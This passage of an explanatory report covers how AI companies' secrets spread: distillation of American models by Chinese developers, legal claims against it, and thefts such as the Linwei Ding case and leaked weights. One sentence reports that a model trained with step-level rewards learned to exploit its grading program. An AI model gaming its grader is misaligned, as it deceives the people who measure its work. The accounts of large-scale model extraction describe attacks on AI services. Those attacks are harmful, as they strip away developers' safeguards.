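These measurements also start when a company releases a model, which may be long after it found the method. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris notes that OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for at least ten months. OpenAI's lead over R1 was about 14 months if counted from November 2023, and most of that time passed before the public saw anything. OpenAI had also finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Shlegeris thinks competition now leaves companies less time to hold back a finished model.

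### Why a gap in ability does not measure leakage

A follower can trail because it lacks the leader's methods, or because it has fewer chips or worse data. Two growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite make it possible to compare these causes. One is the older estimate, mentioned earlier, of a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. The other is the growth in the compute used to train leading models, about fivefold a year. Together they give leading developers about 15 times as much effective compute each year, so a lead of four months is worth a factor of

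15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

A rival that knows all the leader's secrets but trains with 2.5 times less compute would be four months behind, and so would a rival with the same compute but methods that are 2.5 times less efficient. An outsider cannot tell from test scores alone which rival learned the secrets.

The actual difference in chips is larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. By this calculation, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind if it used the same methods. Followers that are only four months behind must therefore be making up the difference, perhaps by using efficient methods of their own, putting more of their compute into a single training run, or training on answers from the leaders' models.

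Buck Shlegeris infers that leading companies have few important algorithmic secrets, since open-weight developers come close to matching them with less compute and worse data. But he adds that many of these developers probably trained on the answers of stronger models, which lets them match abilities without learning the methods behind them. The gap in algorithms can therefore be larger than the gap in scores. The wide differences in efficiency between developers, described earlier, also suggest that some methods spread slowly.

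### Engineers as carriers

Engineers often move between AI companies and take what they remember with them. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Fewer researchers seem to move from American to Chinese institutions. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, and found 87 of them still at American institutions in 2025. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

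DeepSeek's staff mostly trained at Chinese universities. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. Training at an American university is also very different from having inside knowledge of OpenAI's methods. The R1 team has been fairly stable too. The expanded R1 paper by Guo and colleagues lists more than 150 contributors and marks five as having left, none of them among the 18 core members.

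These counts don't measure what the people who moved knew or passed on, and one engineer from the right team could matter more than a hundred others.

Engineers can also pass on information without changing jobs. Buck Shlegeris writes that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that sound like important proprietary information, and that some companies follow rumours about their competitors closely. He guesses that working at a leading company would give him about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the staff he asked gave similar answers. His estimate is about information useful for safety research, so it is only a loose guide to the commercial value of secrets.

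### What rivals cannot easily work out

Some know-how is hard to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none had succeeded using published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built the laser.

R1's training depended on many details that a demonstration would not reveal. One setting in GRPO, the clip ratio, limits how far a single update can change the model. Guo and colleagues report that too low a value made the model worse, while too high a value could make training unstable. They also found that PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, did much worse than GRPO with the default setting in most free versions, but nearly caught up when they changed that setting from 0.95 to 1. A rival that tried PPO with the default might have concluded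 that reinforcement learning was the wrong approach.

The team also describe failures. They tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the program that graded it. OpenAI's announcement of o1 mentioned no failed approaches.

Other advances work only at a scale that few laboratories can afford to test. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). These models did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method produced gains only when the team used models with at least 32 billion parameters. A laboratory limited to small experiments might have abandoned it. Size is not the only condition, though, since the mathematics model that improved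 in DeepSeek's later experiment also had 7 billion parameters.

Published code can replace some of this experience. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how developers imitated OpenAI's GPT-3, found that many relied on Megatron-LM, free software for training large models. The software probably let teams with less engineering talent start, though most of the computing cost remained.

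Even a rival with a complete description must train a model, which may take three months while the leader makes further progress. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. This suggests that they could not learn enough from others to skip many of those experiments.

Some methods do seem to have stayed secret. OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, and R1 shows that DeepSeek's method works but not that OpenAI used the same one. Outsiders also know little about how leading companies mix their training data or shape their models' character. Sometimes several companies hold the same secret. According to Buck Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla rule for sizing models before DeepMind published it. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about its work on reasoning.

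Any history of leaks is also biased, because a secret enters the record only when someone publishes, steals or rediscovers it. The record includes fast replications such as R1 but omits a training trick that a company has used quietly for three years.

### Ideas leak faster than recipes

| | One-line idea | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Reward correct final answers and let the model reason at length | R1's settings, reward rules, training problems and order of stages |
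| How it can leak | A conversation, a product launch or a new employee | Copied files, a detailed paper or several members of the team |
| What a rival must still do | Run the experiments that turn it into a recipe | Adapt it to its own model, data and chips |
| What ends the advantage | Rivals learn or rediscover it | Rivals build one that works as well, or better methods replace it |

An idea that can be stated in one line stops being secret sooner than a detailed training recipe, because rivals can infer roughly where to look from a successful product. A recipe has too many details to pass on in conversation, but it may also be less useful to a thief, since the best settings for one model and cluster may not suit another.

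An idea that is quick to explain can be worth more than a method that takes many steps to describe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an advance's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and the idea behind the Transformer can be explained in a phone call. A rival also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use what it learns, so the same leak can be worth a great deal to DeepSeek and almost nothing to a small start-up.

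How long an idea stays secret therefore depends partly on whether customers can see its effects. OpenAI could not sell a reasoning model without revealing that long reasoning works. The developer with the threefold saving has more choice about what to reveal, because customers never see the training bill. Rivals learn that a cheaper method exists if the developer passes the saving on in lower prices or announces how little it spent, but they may not know to look for one if it charges the usual price and spends the difference on further research.

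## Is copying a model through its answers theft?

Customers never see how a developer trained its model, but they do see the model's answers. Training another model on those answers is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A rival can use it too. In 2026, American developers and three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Chinese officials replied that distillation is normal practice. Whether it is theft depends more on how the rival got the answers than on the training, and American courts have barely begun to consider the question.

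### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation needs a "teacher" model that has a skill and a "student" model that lacks it. The student's developer puts many questions to the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. Training reduces a number called the loss:

loss = −(sum of ln p over every token in the teacher's answer)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token given a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, while one given a 50% chance adds only 0.7. After training on thousands of answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even in reply to new questions.

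Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave the method its name in 2015. Their student model was trained on the probability that the teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to language models usually release only the text, which contains less information, so an outsider needs more answers to train a student model in the same skill.

If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can also learn how to work through a problem. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and those grades can serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning.

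A few thousand good answers can make a useful training set. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team can ask an expensive question once, keep the answer, and train on it repeatedly.

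### What the student does not get

The student picks up behaviour and skills, such as how to fix a program or lay out a proof. It does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or record of failed experiments, and its developer does not learn how the teacher was made. A rival that distils a model trained with the threefold saving gets some of the model's abilities but not the method behind the saving. The rival also needs a pretrained model to start from, which it must train or download.

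The copy is usually worse than the original. In an April 2026 memo on distillation, the White House acknowledged that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Daily AI Bites (2026). It was concerned that they can appear to match the original on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The copy may also lack safeguards. Anthropic argues that it is unlikely to keep the original's refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks, but published no tests of copies to support this.

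Security researchers have sometimes recovered part of a model itself. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that outsiders could reconstruct some simple commercial prediction models almost exactly from their answers. Such a model may contain only a few dozen numbers, and each answer works like an equation that helps to solve for them. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI language models, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The layer was a small part of each model, and the technique could not recover the rest.

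### What the developers allege

OpenAI complained first. In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of using distillation in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies and gave figures. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

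| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its questions to the new model within 24 hours.

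In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a letter that Freifeld (2026) reported on for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the company counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Google and Elon Musk's xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute.

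Anthropic said it had identified the first three companies with "high confidence" from account and network records, and had traced some of the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. It did not publish the records. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and argued in the same post that the campaigns justify limits on chip sales to China. But the accusations are specific enough for a court to test if it ever obtains the records.

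The White House's April memo accused China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns, ASIS International reported. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment before publication.

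### The advisory of September 2026

The broadest accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main American electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The three agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, not a supplement to it.

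The agencies published their conclusions without the underlying data, as intelligence agencies often do to protect their sources. Outsiders can therefore check only the published details, some of which are inconsistent with each other.

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out later:

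| Model on the list | Release date | Earliest DeepSeek model that could plausibly have learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, if DeepSeek worked within about two weeks, or V3.2, December 2025 |
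| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 |

The later versions explain most of the list, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and used the V3 name for new models until December. However, three of the listed models came out in August or September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by mid-2025. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI product names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

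The advisory's claim about MiniMax has the same problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as one of the sources for MiniMax's M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, the claim may refer to a later version, since MiniMax released M2.1 in December.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download it and train another model on its answers, so it doesn't belong in a list of malicious distillation.

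These errors suggest careless drafting and do not refute the main accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar claims separately, and the documents reviewed by Reuters include Chinese papers that openly describe training on American models' answers. But the list is weak evidence about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, because few of the listed teacher models existed when DeepSeek trained it.

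### Replies from China

The next day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded, and the Chinese embassy in Washington described them as an attack on China's progress in AI, according to Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. CNN asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but printed no reply from either. DeepSeek had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1.

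China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. Chen and Li (2026) objected in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence. They also cited the ministry's July claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

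That comparison leaves out consent. Many Chinese developers release their weights under licences that allow others to build on them, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne.

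### How much distillation helps

In its work on R1, DeepSeek trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought one to 47.0% on the AIME mathematics exam, while training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought the other to 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%. For this Qwen model, learning from a stronger model therefore worked far better than learning by trial and error. DeepSeek added that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning.

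It is harder to say how much answers from American models helped the leading Chinese models. If the 16 million answers Anthropic counted in February averaged 2,000 tokens each, they came to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. But developers use distilled answers mainly after pretraining, when much less text can change a model a great deal. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times R1's 800,000 examples, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are just under a fifth of that number. DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies' models.

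A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Anthropic took a position in between, writing that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. To settle the question, a developer would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models and publish both results.

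The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of distillation that it is the core of these companies' work. But scale reflects the companies' effort and doesn't show how much ability they gained. Chinese laboratories have also published methods that Western developers adopted, such as GRPO, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that distillation lets a follower pick up new skills soon after a leader releases them. That would help explain why open-weight models trail by only a few months.

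### Breach of the terms of use

Training a Chinese rival on an American model's answers without consent is foreign appropriation, but it is theft only if the rival's developer used unlawful means. This kind of training, called distillation, is not illegal in itself. The clearest legal claim against it is breach of contract, because customers must accept terms of use to open an account.

The main weakness of a contract claim is that a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The account may belong to a reseller or be held under a false name, and a laboratory that gets the answers from someone else may not have agreed to any terms. A court may also rule that copyright law overrides the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Bright Data had breached the social network X's terms by copying public posts. He reasoned that X was trying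 to create a private version of copyright over material that belonged to its users.

Damages are another problem. A contract award normally covers the developer's loss, and the distiller may have paid for every answer. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for text from its mid-range Claude models in 2025, 32 billion tokens would cost about $480,000. The copied skills may have been worth far more to the rival, but the developer would have to prove that it lost sales because of the copying. If it won, it would still have to collect damages from a company in China.

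### OpenEvidence and trade secret law

OpenEvidence, the medical AI company that called its system prompt a "crown jewel", tried several of these legal theories in 2025. In February it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of manipulative questions to extract trade secrets and build a "copycat" product. In June it sued two more competitors, Doximity and Veracity Health.

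None of these cases has decided whether extracting information through a model's answers is trade secret theft:

- Doximity bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue its allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It kept the right to sue again.
- In the Doximity case, the defendants argued that a prompt cannot be secret if any member of the public can get it by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret and copyright claims. Its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, according to the law firm Steptoe, writing in 2026.
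- The Veracity case was the closest to distillation. OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity had asked more than 600 tailored questions to build a model that imitated its own. It sued for breach of contract and unfair competition, among other things, but not for trade secret theft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported a settlement that autumn.

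Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists as an open question whether information that a model reveals in its answers is "readily ascertainable" by proper means. If so, that information isn't a trade secret.

An American developer suing over distillation would have to identify a secret that the rival acquired. Reasoning that the developer deliberately hides is a better candidate than ordinary answers, which it sells to customers. The developer would also have to show that the rival used improper means to get the secret. Federal trade secret law permits reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as improper, so a rival that opened accounts under false names has a weaker defense than one that asked its questions openly.

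The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a company accused competitors of using a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from its website. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that although anyone could look up a single quote, taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. It upheld a judgment for the company in 2024. A developer could argue that millions of answers reveal its model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the quotes were the contents of the database, whereas a model's answers don't contain its weights or training method.

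### Computer access, copyright and patents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using information for a forbidden purpose. So a customer with a genuine account who trains a model on the answers has probably not broken this law. The risk is much greater for a rival that uses stolen passwords, or that returns under a new name after the developer has expressly banned it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California found a company liable because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

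Copyright gives developers little protection against this copying, because American law requires a human author and a model's answer usually has none. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the answers. Copyright may protect a system prompt, because people write it.

Developers would also find a copyright claim awkward because they trained their own models on other people's work, much of it without permission or payment. In 2025 a judge ruled that training Claude on copyrighted works was fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over claims that it had pirated books, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts*. It is hard to see why a company that may train on novelists' books without asking should be able to stop a rival from training on its answers.

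The objection is strong as a matter of fairness, and it undermines any claim that learning from someone else's text is itself theft. It is weaker against the specific charges of using false accounts and breaking agreements. American developers collected much of their text from web pages that anyone could read without an account. But some of it came from pirate libraries, and using those looks no better than what the developers accuse Chinese companies of.

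Patents do not help much either. A student model trained on a teacher's answers does not use the teacher's patented training method, so the patent on the threefold saving would not cover it. A patent on a feature of the finished model could apply if the student works in the same way and runs in the United States. Steptoe suggests patenting functions that customers can see, because distillation copies them, but warns that courts may reject such claims as abstract ideas.

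Chinese law may offer another route. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden companies to use fraud or get around technical controls to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. An American developer could argue that using false accounts is fraud. It would first have to convince a Chinese court that its model's answers are data the developer holds, even though the model generates them only when a customer asks.

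### Defences and proposed laws

Because the law is so unsettled, developers rely mainly on technical defences. They close suspicious accounts, share warnings with one another and hide their models' reasoning. The three agencies also advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training a copy. If a developer wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

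Congress has considered making the practice punishable whether or not it is trade secret theft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April, defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities, without permission, to build or improve another model. It covers anyone who gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms that forbid using the model to train another. Officials could infer a user's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the questions. The government would publish a list of foreign attackers and consider restricting exports to them, and it could freeze their American assets.

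The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The White House released its memo on distillation the day after the vote, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

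Two other proposals followed. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in August would also expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a milder proposal to have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter distillation.

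The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) agrees that existing laws are probably not enough, but criticises the House bill for relying so heavily on terms of service to define an attack. A company could change what counts as an attack by rewriting its own terms. The bill as introduced also covers any foreign company that carries out such an attack, not just Chinese ones. A French start-up that trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could face sanctions, while an American start-up that did the same would face only a lawsuit.

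## Which AI secrets are known to have been stolen?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-proven theft of AI secrets for foreign companies. He copied documents about chips and data centres while preparing to start an AI business in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Other known cases include leaked model weights, a break-in at OpenAI and copied code for self-driving cars. There is no publicly proven case of a foreign state or company stealing the weights of a leading model.

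### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) identifies as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

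The files described how Google makes thousands of chips work as one machine to train and run large models. They covered the design of its own AI chips (tensor processing units), its systems built on graphics processors, the software that divides work among the chips, and a custom network card that moves data between them. None of the secrets described at trial were model weights or recipes for training a particular model.

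The software designs may have been the most useful part of the files, because the files did not supply the chips. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips has to get a larger number of weaker ones to work together, and Google's engineers had spent years on that kind of problem. But much of the software would need rewriting for different chips.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, about 18 months after he had started. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted those files, but didn't mention the hundreds he had copied earlier. Also that December, less than two weeks before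 resigning, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google found the earlier copies after it learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing.

Eighteen months is longer than the lead the threefold saving would give its developer. A court order to stop using a stolen training method would be of little use to an owner who discovered the theft that late. Chip and data-centre designs probably keep their value longer, because companies replace hardware less often than training methods.

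*Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported that Ding first faced four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that when the trial opened, his lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law.

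The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that Judge Vince Chhabria let Ding stay out of custody until sentencing because he did not consider him a flight risk. The Department of Justice said the verdict was the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. To win them, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, not just Chinese companies. They relied partly on his application to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits skilled people. In it, he wrote that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations with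 a supercomputer and custom chips.

On 20 August Chhabria ruled that this evidence was insufficient and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The timing of the evidence may have mattered, since Business Today reported that the judge found no proof of the necessary intent during the relevant period, and Ding applied to the Shanghai programme in late 2023, months after the main uploads had ended.

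On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years in prison.

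Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The case is strong evidence that a trusted engineer can copy a great deal of confidential material unnoticed. It provides much less evidence of what China's AI industry gained, because prosecutors can prove trade secret theft without showing that anyone used the secrets.

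### The recorder at OpenAI

The second major American prosecution is of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court has convicted him.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Footage from 5 October shows a man identified as Alfozan looking behind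 the television. OpenAI had already found the first recorder by then, although some news reports say this footage shows him planting it.

Investigators also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a voice-activated recorder that would allow live listening and encrypt its memory card. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices elsewhere in the office.

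In late November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) reported that investigators had found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. At least one recorded meeting involved representatives of a foreign government. If these claims are true, Alfozan had been recording meetings before OpenAI noticed.

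Prosecutors point to several links with Saudi Arabia:

- Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture there. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested.
- In May 2026 the same person wrote to him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", meaning that he fully agreed.
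- A Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and son left the country the day after his arrest.
- The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, whatever the amount.

To explain the planned trip, his lawyers told the court that he had bought one-way tickets for his family more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

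Alfozan's lawyers also wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, partly because of the consulate's offer, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked a court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported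 that a hearing was due on 3 December.

The Saudi contacts are relevant to whether Alfozan would flee and might suggest a motive, but they do not show that he gave a recording to anyone. As of October, prosecutors had not said why he wanted the recordings, and the charge does not require them to. They must prove that he intercepted conversations or tried to, but not that the conversations contained trade secrets or that a foreign government would benefit. The offence carries up to five years in prison.

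A recorder in a meeting room could capture a one-line idea, a list of failed approaches or the date of a planned release, and a rival could act on any of these without having any stolen files. It would be a poor way to steal weights or a detailed training recipe.

### A hacked message board and leaked weights

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology in early 2023, and had taken details about the technology's design. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not announce the breach or inform the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. It has not publicly said which details the hacker took, so outsiders cannot judge their value to a rival.

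Model weights have leaked too, but the known cases involve smaller or older models. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, an American company that sells writing and image tools. Its source code and the weights of its image model soon appeared online.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan. The four models together took up more than 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about half an hour. Meta asked websites to remove copies. The leak made little lasting difference to Meta's secrecy, since the company published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use that July.

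Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and others noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. The file was a compressed copy with a hidden watermark. Mensch suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

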